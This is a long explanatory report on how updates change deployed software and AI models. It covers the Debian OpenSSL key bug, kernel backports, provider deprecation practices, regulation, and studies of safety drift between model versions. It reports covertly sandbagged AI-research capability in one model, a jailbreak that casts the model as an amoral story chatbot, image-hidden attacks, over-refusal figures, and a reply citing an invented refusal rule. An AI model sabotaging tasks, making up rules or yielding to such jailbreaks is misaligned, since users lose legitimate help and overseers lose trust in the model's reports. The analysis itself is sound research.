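Reverting a change cannot always undo the damage. In September 2006 Debian removed two lines from OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encryption and for creating the secret keys it needs. *Random Number Bug in Debian Linux* (Schneier, 2008) shows the lines. Valgrind and Purify, two tools that check how programs use memory, had warned in every program that used OpenSSL that these lines used data the program had not set, which is normally a mistake.

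The lines also mixed random data into the seed of OpenSSL's random number generator. Without them, the only part of the seed that varied was the process ID, a number that Linux gives to each running program. Debian later calculated that this left 32,767 possible sequences of random numbers on each of three families of processor. The same seed always gives the same numbers, which is useful in phasing but here let an attacker generate every key of a given kind in advance and try them one by one.

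The faulty version entered unstable on September 17, 2006, moved into testing and became part of the next stable release. Luciano Bello discovered the problem, and Debian published its warning, *New openssl packages fix predictable random number generator* (Weimer, 2008), on May 13, 2008, almost twenty months after the upload. Programs kept working in the meantime, so counting crashes would not have revealed the fault. Each key looked random and worked, so a test would have had to compare keys from many runs to detect that they repeated.

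Installing the corrected package did not repair existing keys, so people had to replace every key that an affected machine had generated with OpenSSL. Some also had to replace sound keys, because merely using a DSA key, a common type, on an affected machine could expose its secret. Passwords sent over connections protected by weak keys were also at risk. Debian published lists of the weak keys and changed its remote-login software to reject them.

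The change arrived through unstable like any other new version, so the update process for stable releases did not fail. But backporting constantly requires this kind of edit, a small change by someone who did not write the program. The edit is also a clear exception to the rule that smaller changes carry less risk. Debian removed necessary code to silence a warning similar to the Valgrind warnings that later helped Freund find the xz backdoor.

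### How often backports cause new faults

The Linux kernel offers the best evidence on this question because its developers record fixes in public and often name the earlier change that caused each fault. They make nearly all fixes first in the main version, called mainline, and maintainers then copy suitable ones into the stable and LTS branches. Distributions take fixes from those branches or directly from mainline.

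*An Investigation of Patch Porting Practices of the Linux Kernel Ecosystem* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared 21 kernel branches from eight distributions. Arch and Fedora move to a new major kernel version every two or three months, while the others stay on one for years and add fixes to it. For each branch, the researchers measured how long fixes took to arrive, how many arrived per day, and what share of the bugs introduced in mainline ended up in the branch.

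No approach did best on all three measures. Branches that took in as many fixes as possible, as fast as possible, also took in many more bugs. The more cautious branches had fewer new bugs but missed some fixes and received others very late. Even branches that put stability first differed widely in how well they kept up, so caution alone doesn't explain the results. Poor labeling may explain some of this. Many fixes have no note of which earlier change they correct or whether they belong in the stable branches, so maintainers have to work it out themselves.

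In slides for a meeting of kernel developers, Leemhuis (2024) listed reasons why backports cause regressions. The team that maintains the stable branches does not have the tests that the developers of each part of the kernel normally run. It cannot easily tell whether a fix belongs to a larger set or silently depends on another change in mainline. It also copies many fixes quickly, which leaves little time for problems to appear in mainline first.

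The rate of regressions is harder to establish. LWN (2020), a news site for Linux developers, recalled that its 2016 count found regressions in stable kernels, though at a rate many people thought low enough. It returned to the question because the number of backports had grown considerably. In LWN's *Comments on "Revisiting stable-kernel regressions"* (2020), Sasha Levin, who works on the stable branches, objected that such counts depend on how carefully developers label their fixes. The share of mainline changes with a label naming an earlier fault had risen from 7.3 percent between versions 4.4 and 4.9 to 15 percent between 5.0 and 5.5. A count based on these labels could therefore double without any change in the quality of the updates. Another reader pointed out that the counts are too low for recent kernels, because people have had less time to find the faults in them.

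Some of these regressions reach customers. A developer writing as tytso described cases in Google's Container-Optimized OS, a system for running programs in the cloud, where a stable kernel update caused more problems than staying on the previous kernel would have. Tytso had told the team to do more of its own testing and not to assume that each update would have fewer of the bugs the team cared about.

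### The cost of refusing an update

The owner of a machine can respond to a bad update by holding it back, but Ubuntu's *Advance testing of updates in best-practice server deployments* warns that this also holds back later security updates for the same package. This happens because Ubuntu's security team builds each fix on the highest version already published in either -updates or -security. If an ordinary update in March breaks something and Ubuntu fixes a security flaw in the same package in April, the April update will normally contain the March changes. An owner who refused the March update must then accept both or neither, unless Ubuntu has repaired or reverted the March change by then.

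Red Hat's updates are cumulative in the same way, but customers can pay to stay on certain minor versions, such as RHEL 10.2, for six years from release and receive a separate stream of fixes for them. Red Hat has to maintain each of these streams alongside the newer versions.

Delaying updates may be getting riskier. Sandecki reports that AI tools are finding old flaws faster and in greater numbers, including some that survived years of human review. An owner who holds a package back for several months can expect to miss more security fixes than before.

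To find problems earlier, Ubuntu asks organizations that already test updates before installing them to run the same tests on packages in -proposed, where packages usually stay for at least a week. If a test fails, Ubuntu can delay the release and repair the package before most users have it, which is quicker than repairing it after many machines have installed it. Ubuntu recommends using a separate test machine and rebuilding it for every run, because otherwise the machine may still contain updates that Ubuntu decided not to release.

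## What do AI providers promise, and what must they disclose, when a deployed model changes?

AI providers promise much less than Ubuntu does for its LTS releases, which come with at least five years of fixes for core packages and a public procedure for changing them. Providers usually warn customers before retiring a model, and some promise not to change the weights behind certain model names. But Facchini (2026) read the public terms of five model developers and one hosting company in October 2026 for *Auditing a Moving Target*, and found no contract that guaranteed a particular model would stay the same or that the company would announce changes to it. Every contract reserved the right to change or discontinue the service. The more specific promises are in documentation, which a provider can edit at any time. Large customers may have negotiated better terms privately.

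### Which names stay fixed

OpenAI gives many of its models two names, a dated snapshot such as "gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07" and an alias such as "gpt-5-mini". The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed only the dated names of the GPT-5 models it was about to retire. In *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer who used the dated GPT-5 mini asked whether the alias would survive. If it did, switching to it would keep the product running, though perhaps on a model the developer had never tested. By November 18 OpenAI had added the aliases to the list, so both names stop working on December 11. OpenAI's use of these terms can be confusing, since it has described "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" as a snapshot even though "latest" suggests an alias.

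As of November 24, 2026, every full Anthropic model ID refers to one set of weights, and a revised model gets a new ID. Only models older than the 4.6 generation have aliases. Anthropic calls it a common misconception that an undated name such as "claude-sonnet-4-6" points to the newest version. Undated names do work that way for OpenAI's models and for Anthropic's older ones.

Google's model names are the hardest to interpret. Google's *Gemini models*, in a September 2025 version, described four naming patterns. A name ending in a version number, such as "gemini-2.0-flash-001", meant a specific stable model, which "usually" would not change. Without the number, the name pointed to the latest stable version. Preview and experimental models had dates in their names, but Google did not call either kind stable, and it could replace an experimental model with another without notice. Newer names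 don't fit these patterns well. In March 2026, Google's cloud division listed "gemini-2.5-pro" both as an automatically updated alias and as the stable version the alias pointed to.

Google also has aliases that end in "latest". According to its changelog, "gemini-flash-latest" moved to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash on January 21, 2026 and to the finished Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19. For almost four months, developers who used this alias got a preview, a type of model that Google had said might not be suitable for production.

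Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, can also upgrade a customer's deployment automatically. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* recorded that Microsoft would start upgrading standard deployments of GPT-4o on March 9, 2026, about three weeks before it retired the model on Azure. A customer who planned to switch on the last day could have received the new model well before finishing their tests.

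### How much notice customers get

The notice periods below come from the companies' own documentation, mostly as it stood in October and November 2026. The version of Microsoft's policy used here is undated.

| Company | Stated minimum notice before retirement | A recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 months for specialized variants; about 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months; 1 month for models not yet generally available | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
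| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: no retirement before September 2027 |
| Microsoft Azure | 60 days, with no retirement in a general model's first 365 days | GPT-4o: automatic upgrades from 3 weeks before retirement |
| Google (Gemini API) | None for stable models; 2 weeks for previews | Gemini 3.7 Flash: requests redirected on the day of the announcement |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | DeepSeek V3.1: withdrawn from shared servers in May 2026 |

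Facchini could compare a stated minimum with the notice a company actually gave in only two cases, and both companies fell short. Mistral gave three months' notice for Mistral Large 2411 instead of six. OpenAI announced on October 14, 2026 that GPT-4.1 would shut down on January 14, 2027, which was also three months' notice. OpenAI's policy allows less notice when safety or compliance requires it, but the company gave no reason. It did follow its policy for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, which each got exactly six months' notice.

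Developers need this time to test a replacement, and the recommended replacement can change during testing. In August 2026 OpenAI advised users of GPT-5 to move to GPT-5.6 Sol, but by November it was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol. If the counseling service's psychologist had spent August reading several hundred conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol, the service would now have to choose between the model it had tested and the one OpenAI recommends.

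Providers also change their policies. In autumn 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice for publicly released models and guaranteed their availability for at least a year after launch. Only the little-used Claude 1 family had a 60-day notice period, which is now Anthropic's general minimum. According to Facchini, this commitment is not in Anthropic's commercial terms, which let the company end a contract for convenience on 30 days' notice.

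A deployer can sometimes keep a model longer by renting it from a different company. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September 10. Cohere's Command R, a model from March 2024, lasted eleven months longer on Bedrock than on Cohere's own service. But moving to another host may change the serving stack. For example, Microsoft's default settings apply content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not have.

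A developer's program can request OpenAI's list of available models and read each model's shutdown date, if OpenAI has set one. The list has no comparable field for upcoming changes in a model's behavior.

### The Gemini preview that became another model

A provider can change the model behind a name even when the name contains a date. On April 4, 2025, Google released a paid preview named "gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25". On May 6 it released a newer preview, whose name ended in "05-06", and wrote in its changelog that the March name would "automatically point to the new version of the model". On June 26 it redirected both names to the finished Gemini 2.5 Pro. A developer who never changed the name in the code could have received three different models in less than three months.

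This was not a silent update by Abraham and Bucknall's definition, because the changelog gave the model's name and the date. But the entry appeared on the same day as the new model, so nobody could use it to prepare. The June redirect went better, at least for users of the May preview, because Google had told them about it three weeks earlier.

Google had warned developers not to depend on previews. It could cite that warning for the preview model, but not for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which it released for general use on August 13, 2026. Eight weeks later, on October 8, Google declared Gemini 3.7 Flash deprecated and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Facchini, who had tested Gemini 3.7 Flash in September, had to treat the October model as a different one. An auditor who had not read the changelog could have tested the same name again and attributed any difference to chance.

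On Google's cloud service, by contrast, a request for a retired model typically returns an error. The product stops working, but the developer can see that something has changed, whereas a redirect keeps the product running on a model that the developer may never have tested. A counseling service could prepare for an error by having its chatbot show a fixed message with the crisis number, so that a suicidal visitor isn't left without an answer. It can't prepare in this way for a redirect that makes the chatbot's advice worse without the service noticing.

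Developers also need to know whether a retired model's name will return an error or redirect to another model. On February 26, 2026, Google announced that it would shut down the preview of Gemini 3 Pro on March 9. It withdrew the model that day but redirected the name to a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, so anyone waiting for an error as the signal to switch would not have received one.

### What a fixed name leaves out

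Anthropic's promise about model IDs is the firmest of those Facchini examined, but it does not cover the router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic. The company tells customers that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause of an unexpected difference in a previously stable model.

Suppose the counseling service uses a fixed Claude model, and Anthropic makes a classifier stricter. A visitor's message about self-harm that used to reach the model might now be blocked. The weights would be the same as when the psychologist tested them, and Anthropic would have kept its promise, but the visitor would get a different answer. Anthropic expects the differences to be "minor", but does not say how it measures them or whether it will tell customers of such changes.

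OpenAI makes a similar reservation. According to Facchini, it says that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year, and that these changes can alter the same model's output.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, shows that a deployed model's behavior and availability can change while its weights stay the same. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported on June 10 that the company had dropped a policy of secretly limiting the model's usefulness for AI research, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Two days later, Anthropic suspended the model worldwide. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* explains, US export controls had forced the suspension, and no notice policy could have helped.

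When Fable 5 returned on July 1, its weights were unchanged but it had a new safety classifier. Anthropic (2026) had trained the classifier to block a technique for bypassing the model's safeguards that a report from Amazon had described. Blocked requests now go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and Anthropic tells the user when this happens. The company acknowledged that its safeguards also block some tasks that are unlikely to be dangerous, and 9to5Google noted that the switch might occur during routine coding and debugging. Both this change and the earlier limits on AI research altered what people could do with a model of the same name, but only this change was public and dated, with effects that users could see.

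A change to a pinned model is harder to show when the provider hasn't announced it. Facchini sent 5,400 requests to the snapshot "gpt-4.1-2025-04-14" in September 2025 and repeated the same prompts a year later. Each prompt asked how much to invest in a startup, and only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied. The overall pattern of nine effects, such as the advantage for graduates of elite universities, differed between the two years by more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.005), though no single effect passed the strictest test. A third run, five weeks after the second, showed no detectable further change. These results would be expected if OpenAI had altered the serving stack during the year, but the 2025 records don't include the model name that OpenAI's servers returned, so Facchini claims only that the output under that snapshot name changed.

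A smaller test shows why outsiders rarely get further than that. *The name is not the model*, a forum post, compared two routes to a model through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to different hosts. On one route, about one refusal in ten cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule. The author's system prompt contained no such rule, and the other route never produced this explanation. Someone who sees only the replies cannot tell whether the model invented the rule or a host added it.

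### Connecting a safety evaluation to the model in use

Providers often publish safety test results with a new model, and some compare it with earlier versions. A deployer can rely on these results only if the tested model is the one that answers the deployer's requests.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, checked whether public documentation makes this connection for 13 companies, seven that develop models and six that host them. To meet its full criterion, a company had to provide three things:

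1. a specific version of the model that it evaluated;
2. an identifier, visible through the API, for the version that it is serving;
3. a clear account of which changes in behavior lead it to repeat the evaluation or to limit its earlier safety claims.

None of the 13 met the criterion. The third requirement is the closest to Ubuntu's practice of writing down in advance what an update needs for release. A company could meet the other two by publishing two matching version names, but customers still wouldn't know whether a stricter classifier or a new system prompt had made the published results out of date.

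The paper also reports four small tests of how deployed models behave. One examined replies that steer a user toward safety without refusing. Many safety tests count refusals, so they would miss a chatbot's reply that responds to a hint of self-harm with a question and a crisis number. Another compared services that offer DeepSeek V3, a model whose published weights let many companies host it. A third compared languages within a single deployment, and the last repeated the same prompts over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness.

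The probes showed that behavior varied with the type of response, the service, the language and the date, but not why. A difference between two hosts of DeepSeek V3, for example, might come from a filter, a hidden system prompt, lower numerical precision or a different version of the weights. Thirty days of probing is also too short to show how often a provider changes a model in a year. The results don't show that any company made its model less safe, or that an evaluation was wrong when the company published it.

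Abraham and Bucknall reached a similar result with a different sample. Seven of the nine model developers they studied published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to trace an API response back to the evaluation of that exact model. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" without identifying which of them belong to "gpt-5-2025-08-07", the model developers call through the API.

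Anthropic came closest, stating that it had tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7, which has a fixed ID. But some of the results for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Using the highest scores is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but deployers can't learn from them how the released model behaves.

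A matching name would still be only the provider's word. Replicate, a hosting company, offers something stronger. It identifies each deployment by a hash, a code computed from the contents, so a researcher who recorded the hash during a test can later confirm that the files are identical. Debian's users can check a downloaded package in much the same way. Abraham and Bucknall found no other provider or host that offered this, but Replicate's example shows that the obstacle is not purely technical. (A hash of the deployed files would not reveal a filter that the host ran separately.)

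Outside testers also face legal limits. Six of the nine developers had terms that forbade benchmarking or restricted competing uses in ways that might cover benchmarking. Cohere explicitly prohibited it, though the company scored second highest for transparency in the same study. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

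Consumer apps are harder still to match with a test, because none of the seven developers with both an API and a chatbot disclosed which dated snapshot the chatbot was using. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy (2026) ran into this problem when it tested how several chatbots handled harmful requests. ChatGPT's app did better than OpenAI's API, but the app had extra protections and also used a different model from the one tested through the API, usually a weaker one and sometimes a stronger one. The Centre could not tell whether the protections or the model had made the difference.

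### What the law asks when a model changes

Rules on modified models tend to depend on terms such as "material change" and "substantial modification", but Abraham and Bucknall point out that these terms rarely come with a threshold for how much a model's behavior has to change. It is useful to check whether each rule would cover a new system prompt, since a few sentences there can alter how a model responds to a person in distress without changing the weights.

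California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the models that take the most computing power to train. They must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", but the largest developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide that a model has changed enough to need a new report. A new system prompt would probably not qualify, because the trained model stays the same, although a developer could choose a broader definition. The law mainly covers catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and not how a chatbot responds to self-harm.

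New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments have made it similar to the California law, so it raises the same doubt about system prompts.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies sign voluntarily, focuses more on effects. Signatories with the most advanced models report to the EU's AI Office on why they consider the risks acceptable. They agree to update that report if they have reason to believe that a change, such as further post-training, new tools or more computing power for each answer, has materially undermined their argument. A system prompt that made a model much more willing to assist with an attack could require an update, but one that made the model friendlier almost certainly would not, even if it also made the model worse at recognizing a crisis.

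Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, a company that offers such a system will have to monitor it for as long as it is in use. But if the system runs on another company's model, that other company controls the model, and Facchini reads the Act as setting no notice period for changes to it. The European Commission has suggested a threshold for when a modification counts as substantial, but the threshold is based on computing power and meant mainly for fine-tuning. Writing a new system prompt requires no training, so it could never reach that threshold.

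US medical device rules come closest to covering system prompts. A manufacturer generally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The FDA can also authorize certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what harm each could do. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission if it follows the plan. Because these requirements depend on how a change affects the device, changing a system prompt could require a new review unless the plan covers it.

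The duty falls on the manufacturer, however. If the counseling chatbot were a medical device, its makers could plan for changes to their own system prompt, and perhaps for a move to a named new model, but they could not describe or test a classifier update that their provider had not told them about. They would need a contract requiring the provider to warn them, and Facchini found no such clause in any provider's public terms.

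Some laws rely on dates instead. New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit, which can serve as evidence for up to a year. None of the notice periods in Facchini's study was that long, so an employer could be relying on an audit of a model that no longer existed. Facchini recommends that regulators require a new audit when the model changes and make providers announce the change.

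Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing "material change" with three kinds of trigger. A provider would have to repeat its full safety evaluation if a model gained a dangerous capability, crossed a set threshold on capability tests, or began refusing noticeably more or fewer requests in a fixed set. It would have to update its documentation if the model's answers to a large collection of prompts differed too much from earlier ones. It would have to disclose any change to a system prompt, classifier, router or similar component within a fixed time, even if tests found no difference.

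Under this scheme, a provider would always have to disclose that it had rewritten a system prompt, much as Ubuntu requires a public bug report even for a very small update. The thresholds are harder to settle, and Abraham and Bucknall offer theirs only as illustrations. They expect providers to object to the cost and the added exposure to audits. Providers could also train a model to do well on the chosen prompts while its behavior on other prompts changed. Replacing the prompts regularly, or letting approved outsiders keep some of them secret, would make this harder but would not prevent it.

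## How much does safety behavior change between model versions?

Providers rarely link their safety results to the exact model a customer calls, so much of the evidence on changes between versions comes from researchers who gave old and new models the same questions. They have found large changes in both directions, sometimes within a few months.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known comparison used models that are now more than three years old. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They wrote 100 questions that a model should not answer directly, such as a request for ways to make money by breaking the law, and labeled every reply by hand. GPT-4 answered 21 of the questions in March and 5 in June. GPT-3.5 answered 2 in March and 8 in June, a difference small enough that chance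 might explain it.

The team then put each question inside a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak instructed the model to play an amoral chatbot in a story. GPT-4 improved on this test, giving direct answers to 78 percent of the prompts in March and 31 percent in June, while GPT-3.5 barely improved, from 100 to 96 percent.

Other changes were less clearly improvements. GPT-4's replies to the sensitive questions shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140, partly because the June version tended to decline in one sentence, without the explanation the March version had given. Both replies count as refusals, but a person in distress might react to them differently. GPT-4 also answered far fewer of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls, dropping from 98 percent in March to less than a quarter in June. A provider may not want its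 model to express political opinions, but the questions were harmless.

GPT-3.5 still answered nearly all the poll questions in June, but 27 percent of its answers had changed since March. When Chen and colleagues ran each snapshot twice, only 3 percent of the answers differed for March and 7 percent for June, so chance explains only a small part of the change.

An update can therefore cause more harmful answers, more needless refusals, or the same rate of either on different cases. Suppose the counseling service's psychologist has 300 test conversations, and the old and new models each miss the crisis in 12 of them. The score is the same, but if the two sets of 12 have no overlap, the new model fails 12 kinds of visitor whom the old one would have helped. To find these negative flips, the psychologist has to compare the two models conversation by conversation, and run each conversation more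 than once.

### Changed habits and lost abilities

The paper became famous for a result unrelated to safety, that GPT-4 seemed to have become much worse at telling whether a number is prime. Many readers concluded that the model was deteriorating. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a response to the paper's first version, rejected that conclusion. Updates to a model normally repeat only its post-training, which can bring out or suppress abilities it already has. A worse score on one prompt may therefore reflect a change in how the model tends to respond rather than a loss of ability.

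The critics gave a good example from the first version of the paper, which tested only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100 percent. They tried 500 numbers that were not prime and found that neither the March nor the June version of GPT-4 was doing the calculation. The March version nearly always guessed "prime", and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime".

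Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-prime numbers of their own, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84 to 51 percent. The two tests are not equivalent, because the critics had left out numbers with small factors, while the revised paper drew on all non-prime numbers in its range, many of which are even or end in 5. The March version may have recognized these easier numbers. On both tests, the June version strongly tended to answer that a number was not prime.

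A change in a model's behavior can be as damaging to a deployer as a loss of ability. Chen and colleagues asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 to write short programs and return only the code. The share of replies that ran and passed their tests fell from 52 percent to 10 percent. The June version had usually added formatting marks around the code, which a chat window would have displayed neatly but which stopped the program from running. With the extra text removed, 70 percent of the June programs passed, so GPT-4's programming had improved even though it followed an instruction that a product might depend on less reliably.

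The same update helped a different product, a program that looked up answers in Wikipedia. The program needed GPT-4 to reply in a set format, which the March version often failed to do. Its share of correct final answers rose from 1 percent in March to 38 percent in June.

Formatting can also affect safety. The counseling service might instruct the model to end each reply with a hidden line such as "RISK: HIGH" when a visitor seems to be in danger, and have its own software call a staff member when it finds that exact line. If a new version writes "Risk level: high" instead, the software won't call anyone, even though the model recognized the danger as well as before.

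According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, OpenAI employees acknowledged in July 2023 that performance might get worse on some tasks, although most measures had improved. The developer Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was declining, but thought the lack of release notes might be a bigger problem, because nobody could build dependable software on a platform that changed in "completely undocumented and mysterious ways".

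### The same attacks on two generations

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), who work for the data company Appen, tested four models and later their four successors with the same 726 attack prompts. Twenty-six red teamers, who try to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses, wrote the prompts to seek help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behavior. Half the prompts were text only, and the other half made the same requests with the help of an image, for example by hiding the harmful words in a picture. Raters who did not know which model had written a reply scored it from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), for a total of 82,256 ratings. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

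| Family | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4o: 19% | GPT-5: 27% |
| Claude | Sonnet 3.5: 9% | Sonnet 4.5: 19% |
| Pixtral (Mistral) | 12B: 62% | Large: 55% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | VL Plus: 39% | Omni: 34% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix and fit the increases of 8 and 10 percentage points that Ford and colleagues report. The main text gives rates for the older GPT and Claude models that are much lower and inconsistent with those increases.

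The overall result for GPT combines two opposite changes. Attacks that used an image succeeded 9 percent of the time against GPT-4o and 27 percent against GPT-5, while the success rate of text-only attacks fell from 30 to 26 percent. Moving to GPT-5 might have made a text-only counseling service slightly harder to misuse, but it could have made one that also accepted photographs considerably easier to misuse.

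A panel of 17 people rated the older models' replies, and a different panel of 12 rated the newer models' replies. A stricter second panel would make the newer models look worse than they were, but it cannot explain the whole pattern, because it would have raised the figures for all four families and two of them fell. The newer models also differ from the older ones in more than age. Pixtral Large, for example, is much bigger than Pixtral 12B.

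Refusals make the results harder to interpret because a refusal and a harmless answer both score 1. The newer GPT and Claude models refused outright much less often than the older ones, so they may have written more text in which a rater could find something harmful. They may also have given more useful answers to people with legitimate reasons for asking, but the study could not test this because every prompt was an attack.

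### Needless refusals and the steadiness of families

Measuring needless refusals requires harmless prompts. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 models with published weights on both harmless and toxic prompts. They calculated the share of harmless prompts each model refused and the share of toxic prompts it answered unsafely. They used two of the 21 models, one Llama and one Qwen, to judge all the replies.

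Across the 21 models, the share of harmless prompts refused was almost unrelated to the share of toxic prompts given unsafe answers, with a correlation of −0.03. On one set of prompts, the Indian model Airavata refused 41 percent of the harmless ones and gave unsafe answers to 12 percent of the toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B was below 1 percent on both measures. The correlation compares different models, not versions of one model, but it is still a reason for deployers not to assume that an update that makes a model refuse more often has also made it safer.

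Al Hasan and Biswas also found that models from the same family, even from different generations, resembled each other more than they resembled other families' models. Between Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 6.6 to 8.6 percent on a test about hate speech, and unsafe answers stayed below 0.12 percent. Successive Qwen models all had very low refusal rates. The evidence is thin because the audit covered only a few generations of each family and its results were not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for refusals and 0.14 for unsafe answers). The two judges also disagreed considerably about which answers were unsafe.

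The attack results follow the same pattern. Pixtral was the easiest family to attack in both generations, followed by Qwen, GPT and Claude, although Claude's attack success rate doubled between them. A deployer choosing between providers can therefore learn something from tests of the providers' older models.

This is less helpful to a deployer who has already chosen a model family, because most of its updates will be within that family. A change that is small compared with the differences between families can still matter to users. For example, Llama's increase of two percentage points means the newer model refused about 30 percent more harmless prompts than the older one.

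### How to read Google's model cards

Google publishes its own comparisons of Gemini models. Each release comes with a model card, a short document that reports how the new model's results on several automated safety tests differ from an earlier model's.

A new model can do worse on safety tests than its predecessor. In 2025 Google reported that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash had done worse on safety than Gemini 2.0 Flash. According to All Global News' *Gemini AI Safety Concerns*, Google attributed this partly to false positives, replies wrongly marked as violations. Google also acknowledged that the new model, which followed instructions more faithfully, sometimes produced prohibited content when explicitly asked. It described a "tension" between following instructions on sensitive topics and keeping to its safety policies.

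The −3.9 percent for text safety in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) is an improvement, because lower scores on this test mean fewer violations. It is easy to misread as a decline, since Google introduces the numbers in these tables as increases or decreases "in performance". For tone, a higher score is better. Readers of that card had to work out which direction was better from the summary or from the colors, which the card explains once as blue and orange and once as green and yellow. The next card, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), labeled each row "Lower is better" or "Higher is better".

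The table below combines those two cards with an earlier one, *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025), and two later ones, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). *Gemini 3.8 Flash* is the most recent in this series, although Google DeepMind's full list, *Model cards*, includes one for Gemini 4 Argon dated October 13, 2026. All figures are in percentage points.

| New model | Compared with | Text violations | Multilingual violations | Image violations | Tone (higher is better) | Unjustified refusals |
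|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Flash (December 2025) | 2.5 Flash | −3.1 | +0.1 | −2.3 | +3.8 | −10.4 |
| 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 3 Flash | −3.9 | −2.6 | 0 | +8.9 | +0.8 |
| 3.6 Flash (July 2026) | 3.5 Flash | −1.35 | −5.45 | 0 | −3.31 | +0.25 |
| 3.7 Flash (August 2026) | 3.6 Flash | +1.17 | −0.48 | 0 | −0.47 | +0.84 |
| 3.8 Flash (September 2026) | 3.7 Flash | −0.4 | +5.4 | 0 | +0.2 | +1.1 |

The May update reduced violations in text and across languages but slightly increased needless refusals. The September update is more worrying for anyone whose users don't write in English. Google DeepMind wrote in the model card that safety in other languages had "regressed slightly", referring to an increase of 5.4 points. Five weeks after publishing the card, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A deployer with users in several languages could have received this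 regression without changing its code, though it could have learned of the regression by reading the card.

Unjustified refusals rose in all four updates of 2026, by at most 1.1 points each time, and Google described them as low in each case. It also described Gemini 3.7 Flash as performing "similarly" to its predecessor, although text violations and unjustified refusals had increased. Each model card compares a model only with the one before it, so several small increases could add up to a large one that no card shows. Debian's britney has a similar weakness because it compares each package with the version already in testing, but it blocks a package whose tests get worse.

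The four increases in refusals total about three points, but it is uncertain whether they really added up, because Google warns on every card that it has improved its tests and that the results are not directly comparable with those on previous cards. Running Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same prompts would show whether they did.

The cards also leave out the underlying rates, so an increase of 5.4 points could take violations from 1 percent to 6.4 percent or from 30 percent to 35.4 percent. Google gives no margins of error, although it expects the automated results to vary. Its staff reviewed the flagged replies by hand and concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly either false positives or "not egregious". The cards do not report how many were false positives and how many were real violations that staff judged not egregious. Google's separate teams of human testers found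 each model's safety similar to or better than its predecessor's.

### Regressions inside an improving average

Insecure code isn't usually counted as safety behavior, but researchers can test for it by attacking a program and seeing whether it fails, without needing a person or another model to judge the result. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, October 2026) tested 32 models this way, from seven families with three successive generations of each family. Every model attempted 119 small programming tasks 100 times, which produced 380,800 programs. One test checked whether each program worked, and another ran it on an input designed to exploit a particular weakness.

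In every family, the latest generation wrote more programs that both worked and withstood the attack than the first did. Even so, programs that worked but were insecure made up 13 percent of all the programs GPT-5.6 Sol wrote and 28 percent of those Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote. For Google's models, that share hardly changed over three generations, because the number of working programs grew about as fast as the number of secure ones.

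Some weaknesses became more common even as the average improved. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, was less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 most troublesome weakness types. Gemini 3.1 Pro often made an arithmetic error in which a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it, an error that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never made.

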